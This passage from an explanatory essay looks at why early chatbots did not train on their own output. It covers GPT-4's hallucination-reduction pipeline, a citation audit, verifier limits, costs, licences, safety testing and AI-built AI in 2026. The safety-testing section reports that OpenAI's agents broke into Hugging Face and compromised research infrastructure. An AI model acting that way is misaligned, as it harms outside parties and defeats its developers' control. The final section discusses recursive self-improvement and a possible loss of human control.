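2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it lists none, the process moves on to another prompt.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations it listed.
4. GPT-4 looks for hallucinations in the new answer. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

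The pairs went into the reward model's training data, and the model learned to give a higher score to the summary without the invented cost. Nobody had to check the individual pairs, so a hallucination that GPT-4 missed in the fourth step would count as an improvement.

For false statements about the world in general, OpenAI instead collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, along with further labelled comparisons. This division fits the research on self-checking. A model has the evidence in its prompt when it compares a summary with a report, but it may repeat its own mistake when it judges a fact from memory.

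OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination together raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. TruthfulQA questions come without source text, so the pairs that GPT-4 generated may have contributed little to this gain.

GPT-4 also judged refusals during reinforcement learning. It used criteria written by people to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or a harmful reply. OpenAI rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised refusals of harmless ones. To get difficult cases, it used models to rewrite forbidden requests as very similar permissible ones. After all its safety training, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to forbidden requests. A widely used product was therefore already trained with an early form of the rubric-based methods that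 became common later.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback does not seem to have added much knowledge. GPT-4 did about equally well before and after it on the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's collection of exams.

### How good were the citations?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four services that answered questions with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. It left out ChatGPT and Bard, which gave no in-line citations in March 2023. Each service received 1,450 queries. About half were old Google searches, and the rest included how-to queries, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers also sent 150 questions from Reddit as soon as people posted them, so that no service could copy answers from the original thread.

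Thirty-four people rated the responses. The two main measures were

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need support,

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations.

Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. If the cited pages fully support two sentences, recall is 50%, and if four citations support the sentence they belong to, precision is 80%. If one page supports the first half of a sentence and another page supports the second half, both citations count as supporting it. A service could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall.

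On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. If each citation independently had a 74.5% chance of being sound, an answer with four citations would have all four sound only 31% of the time. In one response, a service repeated Bard's mistaken claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, this time with a citation. But the cited NASA page reported that Webb had confirmed its first such planet.

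A sentence without full support may still be true. The raters expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and failed a sentence if its sources left out a single detail. The audit's figure includes both sentences without citations and sentences whose citations did not fully support them, although Augenstein and colleagues describe it as nearly half the sentences lacking citations.

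Users could not easily tell good citations from bad. The raters also judged how helpful each answer seemed, and the correlation between helpfulness and citation precision was −0.96. A correlation this strong was probably calculated from the averages of the four services, so it would rest on only four data points. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that some services copied more closely from the pages they cited, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

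Later assistants searched far more, but when Onweller and colleagues tested them in 2026, the cited pages still often did not support the specific claim.

### Learning stopped at release

None of the products in the table changed its weights while people used it. OpenAI's report lists among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience".

OpenAI did train its models on data from use, but in batches. It used the flagged answers from real ChatGPT conversations to train a later model.

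The large developers still released their models as separate versions in 2026, but at much shorter intervals than before. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### Most answers had no reliable verifier

The clearest technical obstacle was the lack of a dependable way to check answers outside mathematics and programming. Training a chatbot on its own conversations would require separating right answers from wrong ones. For most questions, that would mean relying on the user, a source or the chatbot's own evaluation, and researchers had just shown that such self-evaluation was unreliable for reasoning.

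The lack of a verifier is documented, but the claim that it kept companies from releasing self-improving chatbots is an inference. Augenstein and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that accurate reference answers for judging factuality were costly to maintain and went out of date, and called this an open research problem. For example, a list of heads of government must be updated whenever a country changes leader. A program that selected training data using an outdated list would reject correct answers about the new leaders.

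This obstacle had become smaller by 2026 but still existed. Automatic checks had made large-scale training possible for mathematics and code, and models that graded answers against rubrics had extended it to other subjects, with less reliable results. Some work was hard to grade even in a developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks with many steps, succeeded at researchers' requests, but it had to leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

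### Could hallucination be fixed?

Experts disagreed in 2023 about whether a better verifier or better training would ever solve the problem. O'Brien (2023) collected their views for the Associated Press that August in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said, "This isn't fixable." She argued that a language model represents how likely different strings of words are and makes up all its text in the same way, so any true sentence is true only by chance. Further training could make a model right more often, but the remaining errors would probably concern obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them.

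Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the hallucination problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years, and thought people would no longer be talking about it by then. He said a model would have to learn when a user wanted creativity and when accuracy. Bill Gates was also optimistic that models could learn to distinguish fact from fiction. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that every current model hallucinated to some extent, because they were designed to predict the next word and sometimes did so inaccurately.

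How much hallucination mattered depended on the use. The president of the marketing company Jasper called invented ideas "an added bonus". The computer scientist Ganesh Bagler, who used models to invent recipes, told Altman that a hallucinated recipe was "a serious problem".

Bender's phrase "by chance" is too strong if it means that truth has no influence on what a model writes. Models gave higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their wrong ones in Anthropic's 2022 tests, and their false details varied more between samples than their true ones. But her prediction about obscure subjects was sound, since ChatGPT's biographies were already far less accurate for little-known people than for famous ones.

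Altman made his forecast in June 2023, so the two years ended in June 2025. Models had improved by then, but people were still talking about hallucination, and it remained a problem in 2026. Kalai and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published their explanation of why models hallucinate in September 2025. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, but a company that wants its chatbot to answer nearly everything has to accept some errors.

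### Seven calls for one answer

A plain answer takes one call to a model. Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven: one for the draft, three for comments and three for rewriting. This can require more than seven times as much computation, because the model has to process everything written so far on each call.

If a request has 100 tokens, each draft 300 and each comment 100, the seven calls write 1,500 tokens and read 5,200, not counting the instructions. A plain answer takes 300 written and 100 read. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it charged developers 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, so the plain answer would have cost about 2 cents and the refined one about 25. The user would also have waited about five times as long, since each call has to wait for the previous one to finish.

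Checks for hallucination, such as Mündler and colleagues' search for contradictions, could cost even more. No company said it left such checks out because of these costs, but the evidence strongly suggests that they mattered. OpenAI limited how many messages even paying subscribers could send to GPT-4, and a method that used several calls per message would have made that shortage worse.

Self-criticism methods may have entered products through training first because the extra computation is then done once, rather than for every answer. Producing GPT-4's training data for reducing hallucination took at least four model calls per stored pair, but the finished model did not have to repeat those calls when answering users.

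By 2026, expensive products such as reasoning models and agents routinely used extra computation to produce an answer. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI evidently considers this worthwhile for its research, but few people would pay that much for help with writing a letter.

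### Few could train the models that benefited

Self-training on majority votes had worked well with PaLM but hardly at all with the much smaller UL2. A university group or a small company could therefore repeat the procedure without getting the same result. Augenstein and colleagues observed that a few rich companies and organisations dominated progress because training required so many processors, and that outsiders found the models hard to study. OpenAI made this harder by keeping GPT-4's training secret.

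This explains why few outsiders offered self-improving systems, but not why OpenAI and Google did not, since they had large models and enough processors to train them.

For narrow, checkable tasks, the obstacle had largely disappeared by 2026. Researchers had improved open models with 3 to 7 billion weights by training them on problems the models had written themselves. At the frontier, the obstacle had grown. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International.

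### Terms that barred imitation

A smaller developer could avoid some of this cost by training on a stronger model's answers, as the Alpaca team did. But OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, which was one reason Alpaca was for research only. Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 from July 2023, but its licence still forbade using the model's output to improve other language models.

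This obstacle is well documented because the restrictions were in the published terms. But it applied only to distillation. No such clause stopped a company from training a model on that model's own output, so the terms do not explain why self-improvement in the strict sense was absent.

Such clauses remained in commercial terms, but by 2026 developers had more ways to avoid them. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that explicitly permits distillation, so anyone could train another model, including a commercial one, on its solutions.

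### New weights need new tests

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Outside experts tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used what they found to retrain the model. The results of such tests apply to the weights tested. A chatbot that changed its weights every night would be a somewhat different model each morning, so after six months of testing, the results would describe a version no longer in use.

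OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 system card that fine-tuning, and even chain-of-thought prompting, could cause a sudden jump in what an existing model can do, and recommended that safety tests account for this. Most of the improvements in this field involve one of these two techniques. The warning would be a good reason to keep GPT-4's weights fixed, though OpenAI did not present it as its reason for doing so.

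A small change can also do harm without a sudden gain in ability. A test of overall accuracy could miss the damage from a nightly update, just as it could miss the loss of rare subjects in model collapse, and the next night's training would start from the damaged model.

The need for testing was greater in 2026, and some of it was now done during training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, instead of only at the end.

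Another restriction in August shows a weakness of slowing down one model at a time. Early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, so the company limited work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the analysed training runs used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

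### Who runs the loop in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building new AI models, particularly the programming. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Human developers review this code. In this kind of work, a model writes the software and runs the experiments that researchers use to make the next model, and people decide which results to use, whereas a self-training model learns from its own answers.

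The fullest figures come from Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which The News International summarises. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same changes, at least 79% of those changes had both heavy AI involvement and repeated human help.

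Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although parts of the work are becoming automated. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

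The two statements are hard to reconcile but need not contradict each other. The report concerns whether the whole process has become significantly faster, while Kavukcuoglu described a contribution to progress. He also spoke after Google had released three more models, and the head of a company has reasons to describe its technology favourably.

Making programming much faster can have only a modest effect on the total time needed to develop a model. Suppose programming takes up 30% of that time and AI makes it five times faster. Programming then takes 6% of the original total and the other work still takes 70%, so the whole process is about 1.3 times faster. Even if programming took no time at all, the process would be only 1.4 times faster unless other steps sped up too.

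OpenAI describes the same limit. As AI takes over some tasks, those it cannot do become the bottleneck, and computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. OpenAI still believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. It also believed it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

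People still chose OpenAI's research priorities and decided whether to release a model. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes.

Experts disagree about where this is heading. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes some observers who see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, with a possible loss of human understanding and control, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The figures from Google and OpenAI do not settle this, because they show both a rapidly growing amount of AI work and a continuing need for people. OpenAI aims to have an automated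 researcher by March 2028, but acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.
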